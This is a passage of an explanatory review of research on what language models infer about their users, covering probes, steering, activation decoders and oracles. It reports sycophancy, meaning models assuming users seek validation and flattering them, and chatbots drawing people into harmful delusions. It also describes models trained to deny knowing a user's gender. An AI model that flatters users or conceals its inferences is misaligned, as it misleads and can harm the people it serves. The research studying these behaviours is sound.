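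"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in responses to the advice and conflict messages, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses on average. On the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The most common phrases for ordinary conversations were about creative writing, so the models weren't attributing a need for validation to everyone.

People often found these assumptions plausible, and annotators rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's assumptions 4.3 out of 5 on average. The models' structured scores matched people's ratings less closely. Given one message that people rated high on some point and another they rated low, the best models would order the two correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

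To find out what users expect, Cheng and colleagues showed two groups of people 50 of the Reddit posts and 48 messages written to seek validation indirectly. One group judged what kind of support the writer was seeking, as if in a conversation between people. The other group imagined asking an AI system the question and said what kind of support they would expect. Both groups chose between information, reassurance and empathy.

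| Messages | Reassurance or empathy, from a person | Reassurance or empathy, from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests for validation | 94% | 58% |
| Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |

The models' scores for validation-seeking averaged above 0.72 on these messages, closer to what people expect from each other than to what they expect from an AI. Scores and percentages aren't directly comparable, so the researchers also counted how often a model rated the needs linked to flattery above the others. Models did this more often than people expected such support from an AI.

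The gap seems real but limited, since more than half of the people still expected reassurance or empathy from the AI. One group was asked what a writer wants and the other what they themselves would expect, which could account for some of the difference. In a further test with more similar wording, people again expected more information and practical help from an AI. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to models learning from conversations between people, but they didn't test this against the obvious alternative, that developers' use of ratings rewards reassurance.

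Next they tested whether the assumptions affect the answers. They trained probes to predict the stated scores from the activations of two Llama models, with one probe for each assumption and source of scores. They then steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering towards "wants validation" or "wants emotional support" made the answers more validating, and steering away made them less so. Steering towards the assumption that the user wants information or practical help also reduced validation, and it made the models slightly less likely to accept a doubtful premise. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, steering towards "wants objectivity" made answers more evasive. Steering had little effect on answers about trivia or false beliefs about cancer, probably because a model can't correct an error it can't detect.

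Steering with the assumptions also harmed answer quality less than steering against flattery directly, though both reduced flattery by similar amounts. At worst, steering with the assumptions lowered a measure of answer quality by about 10%, while the direct method lowered it by over 50%.

This is good evidence that the directions affect flattery, but weaker evidence that they represent the user. A direction learned from emotional messages might stand for emotional language in general, and adding it would then make any answer warmer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may capture linguistic features that merely accompany the assumptions. One way to check is to test the probe for emotional support on a message in which a woman writes that her sister is desperate for reassurance, but asks only for a clinic's opening hours. If the probe gives a high score, it is responding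 to the topic and not to what this user wants.

### Who can say what is true of a user?

*Language Models Model Us* tested models on gender and age only because datasets with the answers existed. It says that people's beliefs, personality and readiness to trust matter much more. For most advice, a person's goals, knowledge and mood also matter more than gender, and no document records them. Yet AI systems already store claims about such traits. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT memory entry stating that the user fears failure, especially in major career decisions.

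Correcting a system's wrong guess about a user may require the user to hand over more personal information, even for a fact as easy to document as age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced that ChatGPT would estimate which accounts probably belong to people under 18. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, adults have been placed in the version for teenagers, and some may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video to get out.

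The usual way to check a model's picture of someone's personality is self-report. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) proposes comparing the model's profile of a person with a standard questionnaire, and asking whether the person recognises themselves in the profile. Asking about recognition is the weaker check, because people may come to agree with a fluent profile, like the man in Yun and colleagues' study who gave up his own rating of national security. People should therefore describe themselves before they see the profile. Self-report is also a poor guide to knowledge. People who misunderstand compound interest may not realise it, so a short problem would test their understanding better.

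*Language Models Model Us* suggests that a model understands a user to the extent that it can predict what they say next. This measure doesn't require labelling the user's traits, so it could cover traits that nobody has a name for. As with survey answers, researchers would have to check that the predictions get worse when they swap in another user's history.

A harder problem is that the chatbot's answers influence what the user does next. Cheng and colleagues examined eight long transcripts from six people whom chatbots had drawn into harmful delusions. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores for needs such as emotional support and companionship. Those scores may have been accurate by the end. If a chatbot spends 500 messages treating someone as needing constant reassurance, the person may come to need it, and the later messages will then seem to confirm the original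 guess.

Users can also correct a model directly, and some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to. One wished she could reply that she had asked about something only once. Direct correction suits isolated mistakes, but users can correct only what they can see, and the models Neplenbroek and colleagues studied rarely named the stereotyped group when asked outright. A deletion also doesn't always mean that the model was wrong, because people may delete true inferences that make them uncomfortable. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 15 of the 215 inferences were accurate but made the participant uncomfortable.

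To check a model's picture of users' goals, a chatbot could ask a sample of users, before showing its reply, whether they want information or reassurance. Researchers could then compare their answers with the model's scores for the same messages. Cheng and colleagues' annotators had to judge or imagine what the writers wanted because they couldn't ask the writers.

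## Can probes show what a model believes about its user?

Probes could show people what a chatbot has assumed about them, even when its answers don't mention those assumptions. But a probe can be very accurate and still detect only what the user typed.

### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot represents its users' gender. They collect a few thousand conversations and label each one with the user's gender. They run every conversation through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token, usually the last, which gives them a list of numbers h for each conversation. Then they put a fifth of the conversations aside and fit a logistic regression to the rest:

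p(male) = σ(θ · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The list θ contains one weight for each number in h. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 2.75 gives 94% and −2.75 gives 6%. Fitting means searching for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. The researchers then test the probe on the conversations they put aside.

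Researchers have to test a probe on new conversations because it has so many weights that it can match its training labels without detecting anything about the user. If the activation vector h contains 5,000 numbers, the probe can fit almost any labels for 2,000 training conversations, even labels assigned by coin toss.

Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might itself infer the user's gender from clues in the activations. Its success would then be weaker evidence that the model had already inferred it.

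### The first dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to show people a chatbot's picture of them while they talked to it. The chatbot was Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and the probes covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Viégas and Wattenberg led this work, which is the source of their example of the missing flights to Hawaii.

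The team couldn't find real conversations labeled with the users' traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations with role-played users. The instructions named the user's trait and asked for a conversation that reflected it. As a check, GPT-4 guessed the traits from the text. Its guesses matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

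To get the activations, the team added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded h at the sentence's last word. The "reading probes" trained on these activations were 94% to 98% accurate, depending on the trait. Because the added sentence might cause the model to infer a trait it would not otherwise have inferred, the team also trained "control probes" on h from the end of the user's own message. These were 91% to 96% accurate, and the team used them for steering.

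For each trait, the team then asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards one group, then towards a contrasting one, and GPT-4 judged which answer belonged to which group. When they steered with the control probes, GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

The dashboard displayed the model's most likely guess for each trait, with a percentage, and updated it during the conversation. Users could also set a trait themselves, for example "male" to 100%, and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people used the system to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They generally appreciated the display, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control, but it also raised privacy concerns.

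After six turns, the dashboard was right 78% of the time, and less often for women. The probes scored much higher on role-played users. The 78% is also hard to interpret because all 19 participants had degrees and at least 17 were between 18 and 34, so a display that always showed "college" and "adult" would have done very well on education and age.

### From the cue to the answer

In 2025 the same group, Chen, Wu and colleagues, studied several open models in *What Kind of User Are You?* The paper uses causal mediation analysis to test whether clues about a user affect a model's answer by changing the model's representation of that user.

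To test the first link, they varied the user in the conversation and checked with probes whether the activations changed. To test the second, they kept the request the same, edited the activations along the probe's direction, and checked whether the answer changed. Across 120 requests, editing the activations had the same effects as stating the user's traits in the prompt. When they gradually raised the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested also rose gradually.

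These results make it likely that the representation affects the answers, but they don't show how much of a clue's effect passes through it. The word "budget" might lead to cheaper suggestions without changing the user model. To measure this, researchers would add the word, hold the representation at its previous value, and see how much the answer still changes.

The team trained its probes on role-played conversations, but also tested them on a set of Reddit comments by real people. The probes correctly identified the self-reported gender of 89.5% of the commenters.

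### Names and occupations

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on one kind of clue and tested them on another. In their 2,500 training conversations, users stated their gender, race and class outright. The conversations also mentioned other people with different traits, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probes had to learn which traits belonged to the user.

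The researchers then gave four open models messages in which users mentioned only a name, a job or something they liked. In the French model Magistral, the gender probe scored 0.989 on first names, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the three larger models, the gender probe's output for each occupation closely followed the share of women in that job in the United States (correlations between 0.79 and 0.87). The class probe followed hourly wages less closely (correlations between 0.40 and 0.70).

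Training text is a likely source of these associations. The smallest model, OLMo, has public training data, so the researchers could count how often the text described a woman or a man doing each job. These counts correlated with the gender probe's output at about 0.8.

Steering showed that the directions can affect answers. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked a model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, steering along the race direction shifted its guesses from one country to the other. They also found that GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored notes about the user mentioned a sport associated with men, it recommended stereotypically male jobs 83% of the time, more often than when they mentioned a sport associated with women. The GPT-5 result covers only behaviour, because outsiders can't see the model's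 activations.

### Word counts do as well

If a role-played grandmother mentions her grandchildren and her arthritis, a reader can guess her age without looking at a language model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how well a simple program could classify the 2024 conversations from their text alone. The program counted words, pairs of neighbouring words and short sequences of letters, gave less weight to those that are common across conversations, and fitted a linear classifier to the weighted counts.

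| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Text classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scored within the text classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scored lower than the classifier. The classifier did about as well when given only the users' messages, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote.

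Some of those clues had little to do with the traits. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes. When GPT-4 checked the age labels, it agreed with only 88% of them, ten points below both the probe and the text classifier, and most of the disagreements were between children and adolescents. The text classifier just counts words, so it probably beat GPT-4 by learning GPT-3.5's habits in playing the different users.

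Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, because their accuracy generally rose in later layers. But a model moves information from earlier words to the last one layer by layer, so accuracy at the last word would rise even if only a summary of the user's vocabulary arrived there.

None of this shows that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model, because a model with an excellent one would also produce probe scores of about 0.97 on these conversations. As Garg concludes, the scores can neither establish nor rule out a user model, and a real test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait. The criticism concerns only what we can infer from probe accuracy, so it doesn't affect the steering results.

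### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two others. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve without the model, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

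If a probe has an accuracy of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, its normalised score is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40 when the floor is 0.95, and 0.37 / 0.40 = 0.925 when the floor is 0.60. The accuracy is the same, but the second result is much better evidence that the model contributes something.

For a quantity such as age in years, Garg defines the floor through variance. If T is the quantity and O is the simple information, the floor is

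1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

where Var(T | O) is how much T still varies once O is known. If users' ages vary just as much after we know their word counts, the floor is 0. If word counts determine age exactly, it is 1. The ceiling has the same formula, with the full input in place of O.

There is headroom above the text classifier even though everything a model infers about a user comes from the text. The classifier has to learn how words relate to a user's age from a few thousand labelled conversations, while the language model was trained on a large part of the internet. That knowledge, or the model's computation, may let it infer more from the same text.

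Headroom disappears when simple features already determine the answer, as with the grandmother, because the floor is then as high as the ceiling. It also disappears when the input contains too little information, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. If someone asks only how long to boil an egg, nobody can tell their age, so we can't learn anything about the model from a low probe score.

Garg demonstrated the second case with small networks that learned to combine the results of simulated studies, where the ceiling could be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom on the original data and 82% on the new data, so its lower score is not evidence that the network had stopped representing the quantity.

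The normalised score is unstable when there is little headroom. The floor for socioeconomic status was 0.96, with a margin of error of 0.95 to 0.98, so a probe scoring 0.97 could have a normalised score anywhere from −0.50 to 0.40. Garg therefore compares the raw scores for the user traits. The floor also depends on which text classifier the researcher tries, and a better classifier could only raise it.

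Some well-known probes pass this test. Earlier researchers trained probes to detect whether a statement is true, using sentences about which of two numbers is larger, and tested them on sentences about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.97. Garg's text classifier, trained and tested on the same two sets of sentences, scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Wording that reveals the answer about numbers doesn't help with Spanish, so the probes must have used something the model computed.

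### Does transfer solve the problem?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test has the same design. A word counter trained only on sentences like "I'm a woman" would learn almost nothing that could help it classify a user who says "my name's Connor" or mentions working as a plumber. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't measure the word counter's accuracy, but it should be close to chance, so their results are much better evidence that the model itself links these clues with gender than the 2024 accuracies are.

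These results are weaker evidence that the link between occupation and gender concerns the user. Much older programs, which gave each word a fixed list of numbers, also associated occupations with genders, and they had no user to represent. The probe might be detecting that "plumber" is associated with men in the training text. The researchers checked that their probes distinguished the user's traits from a neighbour's when the text stated or strongly implied both. For occupations, they could use the check Viégas and Wattenberg used with cars, comparing "I'm a plumber" with "I'm waiting for the plumber".

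The Reddit result is harder to assess because role-played conversations and real comments share a lot of vocabulary, so a word counter might transfer between them too. Garg's classifier scored 0.76 for gender when moved from one chatbot's role-play to another's, which suggests that word counting alone could do well above guessing. Someone would have to run the classifier on the same Reddit comments to find out how much of the 89.5% is beyond what word counting can achieve.

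### Changing one thing at a time

Another approach is to edit one feature of a message and see how the probe's output changes. *What gives you away*, a 2026 online post, did this with Llama-3.2-3B and probes modelled on those of 2024. It used 48 neutral messages to make 520 pairs of versions that differed in one feature, such as an emoji, slang, more complex grammar or the word "cheapest".

Adding one emoji moved the total θ · h for gender by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. It changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the predicted education, while typos and missing punctuation tended to lower it. Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 messages, but budget words did so in only 1 of 16. British spelling had almost no effect.

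Because the rest of the message stays the same, we can be confident that the emoji caused the change. But Garg's criticism still applies. If the role-played women used more emojis than the role-played men, a word-count classifier trained on those conversations would also return "female" when it found one. Running such a classifier on the same 520 pairs would show which edits affect the probe more than the classifier.

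The author repeated the experiment on three other models and found similar patterns, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. But if the author trained the new probes on the same role-played conversations, they would tend to agree about emojis whatever the models believed, so the similar results would be weaker evidence about the models' beliefs than they seem.

Other edits suggest that the gender probe also responds to people the user mentions. A neutral message gave 94% male, "My wife and I" gave 95% and "My husband and I" gave 97%. The author said in a reply to comments that mentioning a sister or a brother shifted the reading towards that person's gender. "As a mum of three" is strong evidence that the user is a woman, but it still gave 50% male, because the probe starts so far towards "male" that the phrase only offset that starting point.

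A commenter asked whether that starting point came from the probe or the model. After one neutral message, the author asked the model directly whether the user was male or female. The model answered "male" 78% of the time, and the probe returned "male" 85% of the time, so most of the lean towards "male" also appears in the model's own answers.

The post also includes one example of the test missing from the mediation study. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. Adding an emoji to the message changed the probe's output from male to female, and the answer put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards "male", the extra emphasis disappeared. A study that repeated this test on hundreds of messages would be valuable.

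A larger set of paired messages shows that an accurate probe can mislead. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other avoided them. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B told the two versions apart with 98.8% accuracy. A word counter could presumably do about as well, since the researchers had those words inserted deliberately.

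A second experiment added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. A probe identified the gender of the name only 71.7% of the time. The names barely changed the model's answers, while the differences in style clearly changed them. If "maybe" worked by making the model believe that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had a similar effect. So the probe with 98.8% accuracy was probably measuring writing style rather than a belief about gender. The names are an imperfect comparison, though, because people also ask chatbots to write letters for somebody else.

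### Real conversations

Real users rarely write to display a trait. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used over 34,000 conversations from two collections, in which people had reported their own age, gender, education and other traits. The researchers put all of each person's conversations in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising someone's style.

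Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The scores are F1, averaged over the groups so that small groups count as much as large ones. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included, and around 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 50. The probes did best at predicting how well the user knew English.

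This might mean that the models have only a vague picture of their users. It might also mean that many of the conversations reveal too little about the person for any model to do much better. The researchers found some evidence for the second explanation when they asked a much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the traits from one of the collections. It did better than always choosing the most common group for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. But Kimi also chose common groups too often, so the conversations might reveal more than it found.

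Even the probes' modest success might come from detecting topics. In the same collection, women asked more often about recipes and holiday planning, and men about sport and machine learning, so a probe that detected only cooking would predict gender better than guessing. Scores in real conversations might also be low because probes can fail to transfer from stated clues to natural ones, as Holmov and colleagues found.

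### A probe study that would count as evidence

Suppose a team wants to show that a chatbot represents whether its user has children. They could recruit several hundred people, ask each beforehand whether they have children, and give them all the same tasks, such as planning a weekend away, so that the choice of topic doesn't reveal the answer. Before training a probe, they should have other people read the conversations and guess which users have children. If careful readers can't do better than chance, the conversations may contain too little information for a probe to detect, and the team needs longer conversations or different tasks.

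The probe should be trained and tested on different kinds of examples. For instance, it could be trained on users who say "I have two kids" and tested on different users who mention only the school run. The team should use a third set of conversations to choose which layer to probe. The 2024 study reported the best layer's accuracy on the same conversations it had used to compare layers, which favours layers that scored well by chance. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Robbani searched a model for places where the arrangement of demographic groups matches their real differences in opinion. With the groups' labels shuffled, the best of 1,024 places could still reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 by chance.

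Text classifiers should be trained and tested on the same conversations as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe requests. It compares them with four text-only methods, including one that uses only the length of the request, and repeats the comparison on an independent set. Robbani also controlled for wording, since groups with similar names often have similar opinions. After removing the similarity between names, the correlation at one place in the model was still between 0.35 and 0.59 for five of the six kinds of group.

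Next, the team tests the probe on the edited pairs. "I'm collecting my kids at four" should change the probe's output, while "my sister is collecting her kids at four" should leave it nearly unchanged. The team should also run the text classifier on these pairs.

So far the probe has learned to predict a fact about the user, which may differ from what the model believes, because a probe can combine clues that the model never puts together. Robbani found that a probe on one small part of the model came 21% to 31% closer to groups' real survey answers than the model's own answers did. To separate belief from fact, the team should look at users the model gets wrong. If the model treats a childless teacher as a parent when answering ordinary questions, a probe that measures its belief should return "has children".

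Finally, the team should test whether the belief affects the advice. They could use a conversation in which a parent mentioned the school run, leave that message in place, and steer the activations towards "no children". The chatbot should then stop suggesting hotels with a playground for the user's own weekend, but still suggest them when the user asks where a sister could take her kids.

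## Can a model's internal activity be translated into words?

A probe detects only the property it was built to detect. A probe for age outputs an age, even if the most important information in the activations is that the model represents the user as a doctor. Researchers have therefore trained language models, called activation decoders, to describe another model's activations in words. A decoder takes the activations as input, much as it would take text, and either answers questions about them or describes them freely. But language models are also good at making plausible guesses about people, so researchers have to check whether a decoder's answers come from the activations.

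### Training on questions and answers

In *LatentQA* (2026, first appeared in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a decoder to answer questions about Llama-3-8B's activations. They put an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", before an ordinary request, such as "What color is the sky?", and recorded the activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction, for example "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". They trained the decoder, which began as a copy of Llama, to produce the right answer from the activations and a question.

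A decoder could take a shortcut by reading the word "pirate" from the activations at that word, so the researchers often gave it only the activations from the request about the sky. Those activations still contain traces of the instruction because a transformer's attention mechanism copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

In one test, a hidden instruction told Llama to play a famous scientist. The decoder's accuracy in identifying the scientist was 19 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4, which was given the whole dialogue but not the instruction. The dialogue could be ambiguous, since a hint about codebreaking fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, but Llama's activations also contained traces of the instruction. With an ordinary user, everything the model has inferred comes from the conversation, so it is harder to show that the decoder adds anything.

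### Measuring a revealed belief

In November 2025 the research lab Transluce published a study by Choi and colleagues that adapted this method to user models. They trained and tested their decoder on revealed beliefs, meaning those that show in a model's answers to follow-up questions.

Suppose a user asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model suggests a dress. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the exchange and chooses which gender the reply assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. The researchers repeated this with the options in different orders and averaged the probabilities over several replies. If the average for "female" is 0.9 on one reply and 0.5 on another, the revealed belief is a 0.7 probability of "female".

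To train the decoder, the researchers generated examples covering 80 kinds of trait, from religion to how often someone exercises. In each example, a system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation) reveals the trait, and the user then asks something that depends on it. In one, the system prompt reveals that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept only the examples in which the model's reply reflected the trait, about 79,000 for Llama 3.1 8B and 110,000 for the 70B version. Other language models wrote questions and answers about what the model believed. The decoder received only the activations from the user's message.

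Choi and colleagues judged the decoder by two criteria. Consistency means that its answer matches the model's revealed belief. Control means that if researchers edit the activations until the decoder's answer changes from "female" to "male", the model's replies change too, for instance by mentioning suits instead of dresses.

The consistency test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with users who had answered a survey about themselves. For the 8B model, the decoder matched users' reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender.

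Random guessing between "male" and "female" would be right about half the time, so 61% accuracy is a weak result for identifying the user's gender. The gap between that figure and the decoder's 73% agreement with the model is more interesting. If both figures cover the same conversations, the gap can come only from cases where the model was wrong about the user. In those cases, the decoder must have matched the model's belief more often than the user's actual gender, as a decoder of beliefs should.

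But the belief a model reveals also depends on how researchers ask for it. When they asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Only two requests were neutral enough, one for a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and one for an obituary, and they worked only for gender and only with the 8B model. The researchers dropped conversations in which the two requests revealed different genders, so the 73% covers the cases where the model's belief was most stable.

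For the 70B model, Choi and colleagues could compare answers only with users' reported gender. The decoder was right 47% of the time, no better than a coin toss, compared with 26% when the model was asked an open question and 6% when it was asked a multiple-choice one. They suggest that asking directly may become less reliable as models become more capable. Gender is also a sensitive subject, so a model that avoids stating a guess would score badly when asked directly, even if it had inferred the right answer.

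### Steering through every layer

To test whether they could control Llama's replies, the researchers wrote ten questions with the answers they wanted, such as "Lebanon" for the country where the assistant thinks the user lives. They kept the decoder fixed and adjusted Llama's activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder more likely to give those answers. Then they put the adjusted activations back into Llama and checked its replies.

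A decoder that read only layer 15, in the middle of the model, soon gave the new answers, but Llama's behaviour changed much less. With a decoder that read every layer, the answers and the behaviour both changed. One likely reason is that the model holds information about the user at many layers. When it writes a reply, attention at each layer draws on that layer's representation of the user's words, so an edit at layer 15 leaves the copies at earlier layers untouched. Another possibility is that the edit exploited a quirk of the decoder and hardly changed anything the model uses. Such quirks are harder to exploit at every layer at once.

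Reading every layer was not enough for a decoder to succeed at steering. Another decoder read only the keys and values from every layer, which are the numbers attention uses to look up earlier tokens. It identified traits about as well as the others but failed at steering.

Choi and colleagues also changed the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons (single units inside the network) most influenced Llama's inference about a user's country, including 14 for France. They then turned up the France neurons while Llama answered test messages, such as one from a user who can't start the day without kimchi stew. Llama's replies shifted towards France, and the decoder's answers tracked the shift fairly closely, although it hadn't been trained on such edits. The layer-15 decoder did as well as the one that read every layer. So reading a single layer can be enough to detect a change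 in the user model, even if editing a single layer is a poor way to produce that change.

### Activation oracles

Choi and colleagues' decoder specialises in users. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to answer questions of any kind, using about a million examples. Some examples came from Pan and colleagues' data, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the decoder had to predict the words just before or after the text that the activations came from. Researchers can create these prediction examples from any text without labelling it.

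The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The formula rescales v to that length, so activations from different layers all have the same length after rescaling.

One of their tests used versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to answer as if every user were of one particular gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The oracle identified the gender more accurately than earlier methods of examining the model's internal activity. Researchers knew the right answer because the belief had been trained into the model, whereas nobody knows the right answer for a belief that a model forms in conversation. But a belief trained into a model may also be unusually easy to detect.

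*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), also from Transluce, describes a system whose answers are easier to trace. One part compresses the model's activations into a short list of readable concepts, and another answers questions using only that list. If the system reports that a user is Irish, a person can check whether the list contained "Irish" or only "rain" and "pub".

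### The decoder may be guessing

A decoder, like a powerful probe, might combine clues that the model never combined. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the 2025 work, gives an example in which a model represents several facts about a user but not that the user is Irish, and the oracle infers it from those facts.

This could affect Choi and colleagues' result too. Their decoder began as a copy of Llama, so if it recovered some of the user's words from the activations and guessed from those, it would probably guess as Llama does. Its answer would then match the revealed belief without the decoder having read a belief from the activations. The experiment with the France neurons is better evidence, because the user's words stayed the same while the decoder's answer changed.

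Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this kind of guessing text inversion. They looked for phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model had written while solving both a complete maths problem and one with a necessary number missing. The model's internal state should have differed between the two problems, even though the words were the same. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. In another test, about half of its answers were vague or generic.

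*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the problem was how people scored the answers. On a test for sycophancy, the oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". Yet it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a sycophantic case than for an ordinary one 83% of the time. The researchers also built new training questions about reasoning that the model had not yet written, choosing ones hard to answer from the nearby text. At first the oracle's answers became more specific but also included more made-up details. Further changes raised its score for avoiding them from 69% to 85%.

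A simple precaution is to ask the oracle the same question several times. When Bauer and colleagues had an oracle name a secret word, its answers were right 47% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, they were right 94% of the time, but only 19% of cases met that threshold. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence and found that agreement among twenty samples worked best for free-text answers. Agreement would be a less reliable guide for user models, because an oracle that associates nursing with women may answer "female" ten times out of ten for a nurse, regardless of how the other model represents that user.

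An oracle's failure to report a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) covers cases where the concept is present but the oracle doesn't report it.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A question can also suggest an answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle could guess "Russian" from the question alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't need questions or known answers.

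It uses two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z, up to a few hundred words long. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If its attempt is R(z), the loss is the average squared distance between the two:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor's parameters to reduce this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a better reconstruction more likely.

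To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers report the share of variance explained:

1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the two models get it down to 0.15, they explain 0.7 of the variance. The versions for Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

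The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of texts that Claude had written. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some verbalisers' text became garbled while their scores rose.

### The reply in Russian

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, in one case Russian. According to the verbaliser's descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user's message mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

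They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected the cause was faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

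This is strong evidence that the model represented the language it was about to use, but weaker evidence that it had a belief about the user. Faulty examples of this kind could teach a model which messages get a Russian reply without teaching it anything about who wrote them, and the verbaliser might have added the non-native speaker to explain the word "Russian". Researchers could look for a revealed belief by instructing the model to answer in English and then having the same user ask where to renew a driving licence. If the model names an office in Moscow, it has probably formed a belief about the person.

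The case is also weaker evidence of the method's usefulness than it seems. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the language switching to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 put the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 put it first in three and in its top three in six. The people who wrote the description already knew the cause, which may have made it easier to guess. Still, an investigator might have thought of checking the training data without reading any activations.

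### Traits the model doesn't report

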